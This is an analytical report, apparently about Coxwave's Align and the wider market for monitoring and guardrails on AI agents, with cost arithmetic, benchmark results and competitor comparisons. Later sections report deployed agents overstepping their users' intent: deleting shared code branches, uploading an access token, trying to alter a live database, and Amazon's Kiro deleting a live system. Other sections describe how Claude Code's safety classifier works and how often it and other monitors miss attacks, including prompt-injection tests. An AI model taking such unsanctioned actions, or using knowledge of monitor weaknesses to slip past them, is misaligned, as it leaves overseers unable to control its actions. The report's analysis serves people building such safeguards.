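Reviewing the alarms could still be worthwhile. If an employee needs three minutes per alarm, all 2,440 would take 122 hours and cost about KRW 2.4 million at KRW 20,000 an hour. If each of the 450 faults had cost the shop KRW 20,000, like the toaster, the employee would find KRW 9 million in losses. But the review would cost more than the losses it found if the average fault cost KRW 2,000, or if the employee needed half an hour per trace, as TRAIL's annotators did.

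For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.45%. A rate that low is hard to measure. Mohammadi's judge raised no false alarms in 100 correct runs, but its true rate could be as high as 3.6%, which would mean almost 3,600 false alarms here. The shop would need roughly 670 correct runs with no false alarms to be reasonably confident that the rate was below 0.45%.

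Naagarajan and Streif's detector would do worse. With a false-positive rate of 10%, they calculate a precision of 25% if 5% of runs fail and 6% if 1% do. Those figures imply a recall of about 63%, so precision would be only about 3% at the shop's fault rate of 0.5%. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using such a detector to rank runs for human review. An employee with time for 200 traces could then read the 200 most suspicious, however many the detector would have flagged.

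A judge's error rates do not generally carry over from one agent to another, because its mistakes can depend on the traces it reads, as *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) shows. Coxwave would probably have to measure these rates again after major changes to a client's agent.

### Cutting costs with small models

Coxwave plans to do this checking with a combination of small models and other machine-learning methods, because it expects this to use far fewer resources than a single large model. It has not explained how it would divide the work. One common arrangement is a cascade, in which a small model checks every run and passes the suspicious ones to a large model.

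Suppose the small model costs 1 unit per run and has the error rates in the example above, while the large model costs 50. The small model reads all 100,000 runs, and the large one reads only the 2,440 that it flags. The average cost per run is:

1 + 50 × 2,440 / 100,000 = 2.2 units

This is less than a twentieth of the cost of giving every run to the large model. The large model can also remove many false alarms. If it confirms 90% of the real faults it sees and dismisses 95% of the false alarms, the employee receives 405 real faults and about 100 false alarms, a precision of 80%.

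But the 50 faults that the small model missed never reach the large one. Coxwave could make the small model more sensitive. With a recall of 98% and a false-positive rate of 10%, it would miss only ten faults but pass on 10,440 runs, and the average cost would rise to 6.2 units. Each of the 40 additional faults that reach the large model would cost 10,000 units to find. A bank might pay that to catch a mistaken transfer, but the shop probably wouldn't pay it to catch a mistake involving a toaster.

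The savings also depend on a small model that can distinguish good runs from bad ones. Mohammadi tested Llama 3.1 8B, which is smaller than the 14B judge, and it flagged 397 of the 400 runs. In a cascade, it would send almost every run to the large model, and the average cost would be slightly higher than using the large model alone.

Special training may solve this problem. Liu and colleagues trained a model with only 4 billion parameters on TrajBench, a collection of 63,484 runs. Half were normal. In the other half, a language model had inserted an error and then continued the run as if nothing had happened. The errors included incorrect tool calls, unnecessary steps and continuing after the task was finished. The trained model did better than the general-purpose models in their comparison. However, half the runs in such a test are faulty, so the results are little help in predicting the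 number of false alarms when only one run in 200 is faulty.

Some detectors take less compute because they don't use a language model. Naagarajan and Streif's takes about a millisecond per run on one processor core, but it needs access to the agent's activations. Methods like Pathak and colleagues' need only the trace, but they mostly detect runs that are unusually long or repetitive. The toaster refund run was neither, so it could easily be among the 50 faults that a low-compute first check misses.

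Coxwave could look for those faults by sending a random sample of unflagged runs to the large model. But the faults are so rare that a 1% sample would have only about a 40% chance of containing one. Even if the large model made no mistakes, Coxwave would have to check a tenth of the unflagged runs to expect to find five of the 50 faults, which would more than triple the total cost.

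## Stopping or correcting an agent while it runs

Coxwave wants Align to help clients act on an agent's mistake as soon as the software detects it. In its release on The Week's site, Coxwave calls this "AI guardrails" for production environments, meaning AI products that real customers use. WowTale describes it as "immediate detection and response", which is vaguer than the release's "intervention" because an alert is also a response.

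Coxwave says Align will track agents in real time, detect anomalies and allow immediate intervention. It has not said which steps Align would check, whether software or a person would intervene, or what either could do. It has given no error rates or delays. The Scale-up TIPS research is about detecting anomalies, so it doesn't settle these questions.

Blocking would require a different connection to clients' products. Align's software kit appears to send Coxwave a copy of each conversation, and the client's chatbot carries on whether or not the copy arrives. To stop a bad refund, the online shop's software would have to wait for Align to check it before contacting the payment service. If Align only sends alerts, the shop can keep the existing connection.

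### Where a guardrail can sit

NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a free open-source library, is a well-documented example. Coxwave used a different NVIDIA product, NeMo Curator, to prepare training data, and has not said that Align uses NeMo Guardrails. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* lists five kinds of check, or "rails". At the shop, they could work like this:

| Rail | When it runs | Possible use at the shop |
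|---|---|---|
| Input | Before the model receives the customer's message | Remove a card number |
| Retrieval | Before the model receives passages from documents | Leave out an expired returns policy |
| Dialog | As the conversation moves from one stage to the next | Require the customer to confirm the item before discussing a refund |
| Execution | Before a tool call and after its result | Compare the refund with the price of the kettle |
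| Output | After the model writes a reply, before the customer receives it | Remove an invented promise of a voucher |

NVIDIA says input and output rails are the most common, but neither would have prevented the toaster refund, because the customer's message was an ordinary complaint and the agent replied after the payment. An execution rail could have stopped the payment, or detected the mismatch in the payment service's response and tried to reverse the payment.

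Many guardrails also judge text rather than actions. *AgentTrust* (2026) criticises Llama Guard, Meta's family of filter models, for judging a command that deletes every file by the surrounding words, not by the deletion being irreversible. NeMo Guardrails can check tool calls, but the paper criticises its rails for not reasoning about sequences of steps. In August 2026, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, released an open-source language for writing rules about an agent's whole flow of actions, as Han (2026) reported in *AI 에이전트 행동 흐름 통제한다…AWS, 오픈소스 정책 언어 '도그우드' 공개*. Such a rule might forbid any payment without a prior eligibility check.

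A guardrail can also run checks and leave any stopping to the client's application. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* describes two ways to use the library as a service. One produces a reply and checks it, while the other only checks what the client sends. When the service only runs checks, NVIDIA notes that the client's application uses the results to decide whether to continue. Coxwave could therefore sell a guardrail that only runs checks, provided that its clients write the code that blocks.

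### What a guardrail can do

The simplest action is to block a tool call. In one experiment in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026), a language-model judge received the user's request, up to 20 earlier steps and the full proposed tool call, then answered "allow" or "block". A block, an invalid answer, an error or a timeout ended the run.

That last rule is safe but inconvenient. If the shop used an outside service that worked 99.9% of the time, the rule would stop refunds for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. The shop might prefer to allow small refunds during a fault and hold only the large ones.

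A guardrail can instead return the call to the agent with a reason. *GuardianAgentBench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents up to two chances to correct a rejected call. If the problem remained, the guardrail blocked the call and alerted a person, who received the full history. At the shop, the reason could be that KRW 59,000 is not the kettle's price. The model would probably then request KRW 39,000, and the customer would never know about the mistake.

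Rewriting is more common for messages. The startup ZeroDrift checks what agents write before customers receive it. Its service can supply replacement text, recommend blocking the message or pass it to a person, according to SiliconANGLE's *ZeroDrift launches service to check agent-generated messages against company policies* (2026). Rewriting a payment is riskier because the guardrail then sets the amount and can get it wrong.

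Asking for approval keeps the decision with a person, who doesn't have to be an employee. The assistant could show the customer "Refund KRW 59,000 for the toaster?" with a confirm button. Most customers would notice the wrong item, although a few might confirm anyway to get the extra KRW 20,000.

Some faults, such as repeatedly misunderstanding a complaint, call for handing the whole conversation to an employee. The employee should receive the trace as well as the chat, or they may repeat the agent's error.

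Only reversible actions can be undone. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, edits files inside a project without a special check partly because programmers can review the changes in version control, software that keeps earlier versions of files. The shop could get similar protection by holding each refund for ten minutes before sending the money, but it can't take back an email that a customer has already read.

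### When to intervene

Even a good detector can only estimate how likely a fault is, so the shop needs to decide how much suspicion justifies stopping an action. Let p be the probability of a fault, H the cost of missing one and C the cost of stopping a correct action. Letting the action go ahead costs pH on average, and stopping it costs (1 − p)C. Stopping is cheaper when:

pH > (1 − p)C

Rearranging this gives:

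p > C / (C + H)

If a wrongful stop costs $5 and a missed fault costs $95, the threshold is 5 / (5 + 95), or 5%. If both cost $5, the threshold rises to 50%.

The formula shows why a detector can be useful despite frequent false alarms. In the earlier example of 100,000 runs, 18% of the flagged runs were faulty. Stopping every flagged run would make sense at a threshold of 5% but not at 50%. The toaster refund cost the shop KRW 20,000, or about $14. With C at $5, the threshold for such a refund is 26%, so the shop should not block it automatically because of an alarm that is right only 18% of the time.

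It could still ask an employee to review a flagged refund. At the earlier rate of KRW 1,000 for three minutes' work, a review costs about $0.70. Letting the refund through costs $2.52 on average, and blocking it costs $4.10. The review is the cheapest choice if the employee reliably finds the error.

An unreliable reviewer changes the answer. Return to the case where C is $5 and H is $95, and suppose that a review costs $1. The reviewer catches a share d of the faults and approves everything else. A review is most useful at the 5% threshold, where both letting the action through and stopping it cost $4.75. Asking costs:

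1 + 0.05 × 95 × (1 − d)

This is less than $4.75 only if d, the share of faults the reviewer catches, is above about 21%. Below that, asking is never the best option.

All these calculations assume that stopping an action prevents the whole loss. They also require real probabilities, but many detectors produce only a score or a yes-or-no verdict. The shop would have to check how often past alarms at each score were correct. The shop might also set C higher for a loyal customer whose refund has already failed once.

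### What checking adds to the wait

If an agent takes 20 steps and the software checks each one, a check that takes 0.2 seconds adds 4 seconds to the run. Nobody would notice the delay in a job that runs overnight, but a customer waiting in a chat window might.

NVIDIA reports that running up to five guardrails in parallel adds about half a second, since the agent waits only for the slowest check. Over 20 steps, a delay of half a second each would still add 10 seconds. NVIDIA also reports that the guardrails raise compliance with a client's policies by a factor of 1.4 in one place and 1.5 in another. Without the starting rate, these factors don't show how often an agent complies, since a rise from 20% to 30% and a rise from 60% to 90% are both increases by a factor of 1.5.

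Delays can be far longer for robots, where a check may have to reason about a physical plan. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) found that the slowest guardrail it tested made safe tasks take 20.4 times as long. In one arrangement, Llama Guard reduced the time by 9%, probably because it wrongly stopped some safe tasks early.

One remedy is to use smaller models. NVIDIA recommends several small, specialised models for this reason, and Coxwave also plans to use small ones. Another is to check fewer steps. Claude Code skips its main check for actions that only read files and for edits inside the project. Similarly, the shop could let its assistant look up orders freely and check only the payments it makes.

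Checking fewer steps also saves money. ZeroDrift charges one cent per message, so checking all 20 steps of a run would cost $0.20. If one run in 200 contains a $14 mistake and the guardrail prevents 90% of these mistakes, it saves about $0.06 per run. That would justify paying one cent to check a single payment, but not $0.20 to check every step.

### Tests on business tasks and attacks

Naik and colleagues, most of whom work for the agent company Vectara, tested guardrails on 580 simulated tasks in areas such as customer service, email and finance. Claude Opus 4.5 originally failed 151 of them. With checks for missing or invalid details, skipped tools and unnecessary calls before each tool call, it succeeded in 30 of those 151 (19.9%). It failed only two of the 429 tasks it had originally completed (0.5%).

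Most of the improvement is probably real. Some of the 30 might have succeeded on a second attempt anyway, but random variation would also have turned successes into failures, and that happened only twice. A bigger concern is that Claude Sonnet 4.5 helped create the tasks, ran the checks and graded the results, so its checks may have been good at finding the same kinds of error that it tends to detect when grading. The guardrails also did not fix four out of five failures.

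The guardrails improved the score more than extra safety instructions did for all six models. They added between 2.8 and 7.7 points, while the instructions changed the score by between −0.3 and +5.5 points.

Other tests use prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or other text to make the agent work for them. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to judge each tool call before the agent carries it out. Averaged over two sets of these attacks, the model reduced the attacks' success rate by 77.3%. The published figures imply a fall from about 23% to 5%. The agent's score on legitimate tasks dropped by 2.8 points.

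The same guardrail did worse on AgentHarm, where users themselves ask for harmful things. It reduced the score for harmful actions from 22.8 to 3.4, but also lowered the share of harmless tasks completed from 70.9% to 52.8%. A shop that lost a quarter of its completed tasks would probably switch the guardrail off.

Zheng and colleagues also found that rival models tended to block either too much or too little:

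| Model | Unsafe cases caught | Safe cases wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG-Qwen3-4B | 98.8% | 73.5% |
| ShieldAgent-THU | 96.4% | 57.7% |
| TS-Guard | 74.7% | 5.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a general model | 22.2% | 1.1% |

If one action in 200 were unsafe, about 6% of TS-Guard's alarms would be correct, just above the 5% threshold. Only 0.7% of AgentDoG's alarms would be correct, even though it catches nearly all unsafe actions. Filters designed for chat also did poorly. On one set of agent steps, Qwen3Guard flagged none of the unsafe ones.

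Rule-based monitors can raise as many false alarms as model-based ones. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites research in which monitors based on formal rules caught most attacks but also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs. False alarms also depend on where the monitor is placed. In the robot tests, Llama Guard wrongly flagged 2.68% of safe tasks when it checked what the robot perceived, but 18.39% when it checked the robot's plan.

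There is less evidence on Korean. The closest figure comes from *KSAFE-MM* (2026), which tests whether AI models produce content that is harmful in a Korean cultural setting. Its automated judge agreed with human annotators on 81.3% of 300 responses, with a kappa of 0.626. The judge assessed finished answers, so this result does not show how well a guardrail would stop a Korean-speaking agent's mistakes. Stopping them may be harder because Korean speakers often omit the subject or object of a sentence, which the guardrail must then infer from earlier messages.

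### Anthropic's check for Claude Code

Anthropic provides the most detailed figures on a guardrail in everyday use. Claude Code originally asked users to approve each command or file change. In "auto mode", a language model makes most of these decisions by classifying actions as safe or unsafe.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that checks an agent's actions in two stages. The first stage makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a slower second stage reasons about the case. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision. After a block, Claude looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system brings in the user.

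On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the first stage alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, while the full check blocked 0.4%. The full check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. If one action in 200 were dangerous, about half of the actions it blocked would be dangerous, a far higher share than for any model in the table above.

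In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up some code has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside test that found much worse results. The test covered 253 actions in scenarios that varied in how much an action could affect and how risky the setting was. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the unauthorised actions and blocked 19.8% of the authorised ones. It therefore blocked both kinds at about the same rate, so a block was almost no evidence of whether the user had given permission.

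Part of the gap is due to actions that auto mode never sends to its classifier, but the miss rate was still 70.3% among the riskier actions that do reach it. The scenarios seem to have concentrated on how far a user's permission extends, a question that Anthropic's own analysis identified as difficult. The results are therefore a poor guide to everyday use, but a warning for a company whose customers give vague instructions.

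People asked to approve commands can miss dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each worked on a coding task during which one permission request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Testers blocked the command 13.6% of the time, less than the 21% needed to justify a $1 review in the earlier example. Their rate was about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

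People might be more careful with their own files than in a test environment, and Anthropic was testing its own product. Even so, the decline during sessions is a problem for any guardrail that relies on approval.

### Outside suppliers or built-in checks

Suppliers like Coxwave argue that companies shouldn't leave checking to the firms that make the models. Shilov of White Circle, which sells such controls, told Fortune (2026) that model makers have mixed incentives to build them. Shilov also argued that companies must define good behaviour in their own products, since a customer service bot might promise a refund it has no authority to give. Geordie, a security startup, promises vendor-independent monitoring of every type of agent, according to another Fortune (2026) article. Both companies profit if clients believe these arguments, but the one about coverage is sound. Without a tool that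 covers every agent, a bank with agents built on Claude, GPT and a Korean model would need to learn three sets of controls and compare three kinds of report.

An outside check can also be easy to add. In October 2026, the Korean company ITCEN Cloit presented one that screens questions and answers without changes to a client's existing chatbot or agents, as Kim (2026) reported in *AI 탈옥·정보 유출 막는다…아이티센클로잇, 기업용 '가드레일' 공개*. But to catch the toaster refund, a supplier would need access to tool calls, which takes more work to set up and requires the client to share more data.

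Model makers have technical advantages over outside suppliers because they can use a model's internal activations, which outsiders usually can't get, and learn from their own staff's use of the product. Anthropic has also stopped charging most Claude Code subscribers for the extra computing that auto mode needs, which is hard for a separate company to match. A supplier's independence matters less if outsiders test the model maker's built-in check. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked auto mode, and after Anthropic strengthened it, the miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

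The client knows its own rules best. The shop could have customers select an item from their order, then program the payment service to reject any refund that differs from that item's price. This would have stopped the toaster refund without a language model, a noticeable delay or a monthly fee. But someone has to think of each rule in advance, so an outside supplier is more useful for faults nobody predicted, particularly if it has seen similar ones at other clients.

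Whoever supplies a monitor, it offers weaker protection if the agent can alter it.

Companies can combine these approaches. Claude Code applies a customer's own "deny" and "ask" rules before Anthropic's classifier decides. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes how Gusto, an American payroll company, also sends its agents' connections to outside tools through a separate layer of controls. One Gusto engineer still turns auto mode off for work on live systems and checks each tool call by hand, because a mistake there could be catastrophic.

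## Competitors, AI agent incidents and Korean law in 2026

The lead investor said it invested because it expected fast-growing demand for ways to keep AI agents reliable. Over the next eleven months, large Korean companies adopted AI widely and investors put bigger sums into some of Coxwave's rivals. There is almost no public record of what Coxwave did in that time. A Korean AI law that took effect a week after the round gives some companies a reason to monitor their systems, but a weaker one than monitoring vendors might hope for.

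### Coxwave since the round

The latest event with a reliable date is Coxwave's hackathon with OpenAI on 20 January 2026. On the event page, OpenAI and Coxwave describe Align as an analytics engine for conversational products, although the hackathon's theme was getting several agents to work together.

Coxwave also had a stand in the startup area of MWC, the mobile industry's trade fair in Barcelona. Its exhibitor entry gives no year and describes Align in the same words as the hackathon page. If the entry is for the 2026 fair, which ran from 2 to 5 March according to Financial News' *Korea Unveils Low-Power AI Network Technology at MWC* (2026), it is slightly newer than the hackathon. The entry lists the company's growth stage as "Series A", but this is poor evidence of another funding round because the form may not have had a Pre-Series A option.

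Coxwave's AWS Marketplace listing is also undated. It includes "agentic assistants" among the products Align can analyse and advertises saving chatbot data in real time, but it doesn't advertise any ability to block things.

There is no public sign that Coxwave has released its agent monitoring, signed a customer for it or raised more money. This is weak evidence of how the company is doing. Business software companies often try new products privately with existing clients, and banks and insurers don't always let suppliers name them. Coxwave also had no urgent need to raise money. If an employee costs KRW 100 million a year including overheads, the KRW 7 billion it raised would pay for a team of 35 for two years, even with no revenue.

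### Did demand grow as the investors expected?

Demand for AI grew among Korean companies. When Anthropic opened its Seoul office in June 2026, it announced that NAVER, Korea's largest internet company, had given Claude Code to its entire engineering organisation. It also said Samsung SDS was deploying Claude to employees across Samsung Electronics, and LG CNS to thousands of its own staff. Anthropic was advertising its own product, but the companies it named could contradict it if the claims were false.

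Yun reported in *KTCorporation Secures Partnerships with the Four Major Commercial Banks* (2026) that the telecom company KT won 22 AI transformation (AX) projects from financial companies in the first half of the year and now works with four of Korea's five major commercial banks. At Seoul's AI Expo in May, which drew about 330 exhibitors, consultants from Samil PwC noticed growing interest in how to run AI after adopting it (*AI Expo Korea 2026 참관 리포트*, 2026). That is close to what Coxwave sells, though the consultants were exhibiting their own tools.

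In mid-2025, McKinsey, which sells advice on adopting AI, surveyed 1,993 people in 105 countries for its report on the state of AI. Of these respondents, 23% said their organisations were expanding the use of agents in at least one part of the business, and another 39% said theirs were experimenting with them. The survey was done before Coxwave's round, so it doesn't show how the market grew afterwards.

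A second figure that often appears in sales material comes from a Salesforce survey in which 83% of IT leaders thought agents created new security problems. Salesforce security adviser Kim Nam-hyun cites it in *Agentforce에서의 차세대 보안 전략*, a presentation on securing AI agents. The results are preliminary, from the United States in January 2025, and the presentation gives no sample size. Salesforce sells both agents and the controls for them. A better survey would still only measure worry, and many worried companies will make do with the controls that come with the agents they buy.

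The investors' argument has a gap, because a bank that starts using agents needs some way to check them but can get one from the model maker, the company that installed the agents or its own engineers. There is less evidence that companies are paying independent specialists, and the best of it comes from Coval, an American startup.

### What Coval sells

Coval tests AI agents that talk on the phone. In June 2026 it raised $28 million in a Series A round led by the venture capital firm Norwest, bringing its total since its launch in 2024 to $31 million, according to Dina (2026), in *Coval raises $28M to stress-test AI voice agents*. The round was almost six times the size of Coxwave's. Before it, Coval had raised about $3 million, less than half of what Coxwave had by then. Coval was raising money at a later stage, and American rounds tend to be larger than Korean ones, so the difference is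 better evidence of investors' interest in the field than of which company has the better product.

Coval's founder, Brooke Hopkins, previously built testing systems at Waymo, the self-driving car company. Hopkins's team there ran millions of simulated miles for every change to the software. Coval applies the same idea to calls. A voice agent uses one model to transcribe what the caller says, another to work out a reply and a third to speak it, so an error can start in any of them. If the first model transcribes "kettle" as "petal", the second may look up the wrong product and the third will speak the wrong answer.

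Simulation can expose fairly rare faults cheaply. Suppose the online shop has a phone agent that refunds the wrong item in one call out of 200. The chance of seeing the fault at least once in n simulated calls is:

1 − 0.995ⁿ

With 600 calls, the chance is about 95%. Making those test calls by hand, at four minutes each, would take an employee 40 hours, and they would have to be repeated after every update. But simulated callers only test situations that someone thought to include. If they all order a single item, none will expose an agent that confuses two items in the same order.

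Testing before release and monitoring afterwards complement each other, and Coval sells both. Its press release, carried in Venture Capital Access Online's *Coval Raises $28 Million Series A to Define Safety and Reliability* (2026), describes its product as simulation, observability and labelling for voice and chat agents. The chat part overlaps directly with Align. SiliconANGLE reported that Coval plans to spend the new money on sales staff, engineers who help clients set up the software, deeper simulation, and more tools for monitoring and human review.

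More than 60 organisations work with Coval, including the video-call company Zoom, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Coval raises $28M series A to address AI voice agent reliability, compliance*. The number comes from Coval's executives and may include free trials, but it is still the strongest sign that companies want outside help checking agents. Coval also cites more than $7 billion invested in its sector in the first quarter of 2026 and a forecast that the market will exceed $20 billion by 2031. Those sums seem to cover voice agents in general, so only a small part could go to the companies that test the agents.

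### Other startups in the field

Certiv, a Seattle startup, sells something closer to what Coxwave has planned. Its software scores the risk of each action a coding or office agent tries to take, compares the action with the client's policies and stops dangerous actions in real time. In March 2026, Certiv was working with early customers, according to Venture Capital Access Online. Coxwave had announced its own version two months earlier, but Certiv already had a product to show.

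ZeroDrift's service checks the messages that AI agents send to customers. Its September 2026 release imports a client's existing written policies from Notion, Linear and Google Drive and turns them into rules that software can enforce, SiliconANGLE reported. The client doesn't have to program each rule, though any vagueness in a policy will presumably carry over into the rule.

Several other companies have raised more than Coxwave. Resect AI raised $25 million in September 2026. SelectStar, a Korean company that supplies training data for AI models and evaluates how well they work, has raised $17.7 million. A former executive of the software company Atlassian raised $65 million for a "secure AI agent operating system", according to Axios' *Former Atlassian exec raises $65M for a secure AI agent operating system* (2026). Such a system could include monitoring among its features, and would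 then compete with Coxwave even if customers bought it for other reasons.

The products differ mainly in when they act:

| Company | What it checks | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Coval | Phone and chat agents' behaviour in simulated and real conversations | Mostly before release |
| ZeroDrift | Messages written by agents | Before the customer receives them |
| Certiv | Actions of coding and office agents | Before the action |
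| Coxwave's Align, as sold | Conversations between people and AI products | Afterwards |
| Coxwave's Align, as planned | Agents' steps and final answers | During the run |

Certiv's product is the most likely of these to have stopped the toaster refund, if the shop had a policy on matching refunds to the item in the complaint. ZeroDrift's would have received only a polite message saying that the money was on its way.

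### Larger companies buy or build the same tools

Large technology companies have been buying firms that test and monitor AI. In the same week as Coxwave's round, the database company ClickHouse announced it had bought Langfuse, a tool for examining traces. In March 2026 OpenAI announced it would buy Promptfoo, whose software searches AI applications for security flaws. A year earlier, the cloud company CoreWeave had agreed to buy Weights & Biases, which makes tools for developing and evaluating AI models.

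These deals are encouraging for Coxwave's investors, because a sale to a larger company is one way they could get their money back. They could also make it harder for Coxwave to win customers, since a company that already stores its data with ClickHouse now has a reason to use Langfuse, and a developer who builds with OpenAI may get testing tools from OpenAI. But OpenAI's purchase strengthens the independent suppliers' argument that model makers shouldn't check their own models.

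About two weeks after CoreWeave announced its deal for Weights & Biases, LG CNS signed a memorandum of understanding with Weights & Biases to develop ways of running agents and to look for business together in Korea, Coxwave's home market, according to LG's *美 AI 기업과 손잡고 ‘에이전틱 AI’ 시대 선도* (2025). Such memorandums usually commit neither side to much, but LG CNS runs computer systems for a large part of LG Group and can introduce a tool to Korean companies much faster than a startup could.

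Other companies add guardrails to products they already sell. UiPath, whose software automates office work, already had checks for personal data and prompt injection, and it added three new types of guardrail in May 2026. One looks for hate speech, violence and similar content, and another looks for leaks of intellectual property. According to UiPath's *May 2026* (2026), clients can turn them on in an agent's settings. The content check can run before or after a step and cover the whole agent, its language model or its tools.

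Neither of those two checks would detect that an agent had refunded a toaster instead of a kettle. A specialist has the best chance to compete on errors like this. Hate speech detection works about equally well for a shop and a hospital, so a large vendor can build it once and sell it to everyone, but detecting a wrong refund requires knowledge of the client's orders and rules. The drawback for Coxwave is that collecting this knowledge for each client takes staff time, which makes the software business look more like consulting.

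The consulting business has large competitors too. KT's 22 projects came from a single industry in six months, while Coxwave's consulting arm had served just over ten clients in total by January. Megazone Cloud, a large Korean cloud services company, told reporters in May that companies running many agents need a "conductor" to control them, according to Asia Business Daily's *Work That Took Three Days Now Done in One Hour*. Megazone Cloud has more than 150 specialists who install AI at clients' offices. Yun (2026) reported in *Taking Down ‘AI’ Signs and Putting Up ‘AX’* that by August, smaller technology firms such as Namu Tech were changing their names or signs from "AI" to "AX". Coxwave's consulting arm had the "AX" name early, but the name alone no longer distinguishes it.

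### What a small Korean company can gain at home

Language is the most obvious advantage. A model trained mostly on English can misclassify a polite complaint in Korean as satisfaction. A company with years of Korean conversation data can test its software on such cases, while a foreign rival would have to find or buy the data.

This advantage will probably shrink. Under its agreement with Korea's science ministry, Anthropic will work with the Korea AI Safety Institute, a government body, to evaluate the safety of models in Korean. If the results improve the models' Korean, every company that uses them as judges will benefit, wherever it is based. Coxwave could still learn from its clients' conversations, if their contracts allow it.

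Local suppliers have less of an advantage than it seems with the many Korean companies that don't want customers' conversations to leave the country. Hanwha Solutions, an energy and chemicals company, uses Claude through Amazon's cloud in a way that meets strict requirements on keeping data in the region, and a foreign monitoring company could rent the same kind of servers.

Personal contacts may matter more. A bank nervous about agents may want a supplier whose engineers can come to its office the same afternoon and explain an error in Korean. But KT already works with most of the big banks, so Coxwave might do better as a subcontractor supplying monitoring for a larger company's projects than as a rival for the whole contract.

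LG Uplus, another telecom company, took ten Korean AI startups to MWC in 2026. It had already worked with five of them for about a year in areas such as security and small language models. Three of those five made the final 20 for the fair's startup awards, according to Asia Business Daily's *LG Uplus to Showcase 10 Korean AI Startups at MWC26*. One of the three was Aim Intelligence, a Seoul company that tests AI systems for weaknesses and sells guardrails. This gives Coxwave a direct Korean competitor supported by a large telecom company, although Coxwave's own backers include Hyundai Motor's investment arm.

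The government also helps create demand. The national AI strategy committee's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), an action plan for 2026–2028, aims to make Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. Its twelve priorities include AI transformation (AX) in industry, public bodies and the regions. One voucher scheme has KRW 26 billion to help companies adopt AI, enough for about 20 projects at roughly KRW 1.3 billion each, according to Asia Business Daily's *Modusign Selected as AX One-Stop Voucher Supplier*. There is no sign that Coxwave has applied. The full funding for one project would equal almost a fifth of what it raised in January, though it would probably have to share the money with cloud and data suppliers.

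In August the science ministry and an industry association opened AX360, a website where companies can search for Korean AI suppliers by technology and industry (Shin & Kim, *AX 원스톱 지원 포털 『AX360°』 서비스 개시*, 2026). Small companies with little money for advertising gain the most from it, but buyers will also see their competitors there.

### Anthropic's Seoul office

Anthropic's arrival in Korea changes the value of Coxwave's best-known partnership. In March 2025 Anthropic had no office there and needed a local company to run its first event. By June 2026 it had an office, a head of Korean operations with three decades of experience, and its own contacts. It held a building day for more than 100 founders and developers with BASS Ventures, an investment firm, and planned a hackathon with the coding company Replit and two Korean investors. The announcement does not mention Coxwave.

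The omission suggests that Coxwave can no longer count on being Anthropic's first contact for meeting Korean developers. It doesn't mean the two companies fell out, since Anthropic was presenting new partnerships and had little reason to list an old one.

Anthropic is also building a sales network in Korea. It chose Korean resellers in late 2025 and has since hired staff to work with them, according to Financial News' *Anthropic Strengthens Domestic Partner Channel Sales* (2026). If more companies use Claude, there will be more agents to monitor, and resellers could offer Align alongside Claude. They could also refer clients to Anthropic's built-in controls instead.

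Channel Corp, one of the Korean startups in the announcement, uses Claude in a customer service product that answers inquiries and analyses service and sales data. More than 230,000 companies in Korea, Japan and the United States use the product. An online shop that buys it gets an assistant and some analysis of its conversations in one subscription. Coxwave would have to persuade that shop that separate software finds enough extra problems to justify at least $599 a month.

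### When deployed agents overstepped

Two companies' disclosures from early 2026 give a more practical test of the product Coxwave describes. Anthropic's article on Claude Code's auto mode, published in March, lists three examples from the company's internal log of agent misbehavior. One agent misunderstood an instruction and deleted branches, which are separate versions of a project's code, from a shared server. Another uploaded an engineer's access token, a kind of password, to an internal computing cluster. A third tried to change the structure of a live database. Anthropic blames overeagerness, meaning that the agents took steps their users had not intended while trying to finish their tasks.

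The deleted branches resemble the toaster refund, because programmers often delete old branches and the command itself looks fine. Coxwave plans to analyse whole conversations to catch this kind of fault, though Anthropic's own check also has difficulty detecting it. An alert a minute after the deletion would still have been useful, because programmers can usually restore branches from copies.

The uploaded token is much easier to catch. Access tokens follow recognisable patterns, so a short program can search each outgoing tool call for one without a language model. Here too, an alert after the upload helps because the engineer can cancel the token before anyone misuses it.

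The best way to protect the live database is to make sure the agent cannot change it. A guardrail could have required approval before any command that affected a live system, but the database's own permissions could have done the same, and an agent cannot override those. Monitoring is more useful for detecting permissions that someone has set too loosely.

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had deleted and rebuilt part of a live system the previous December, interrupting a service for 13 hours. Amazon blamed human error, not AI, saying an engineer's access settings had been wrong. It said the interruption affected only a tool that customers use to track their costs, in one of its two regions in mainland China. Amazon then required a second person to review access to live systems.

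Both accounts can be true, since the settings allowed the deletion and the agent chose it. A monitor of the kind Coxwave has planned could have flagged the deletion, because agents rarely delete a live environment, but the service would already have been going down when the alert arrived. Preventing the interruption would have required software that could hold the command and someone awake to review it, whereas Amazon's remedy does not require anomaly detection.

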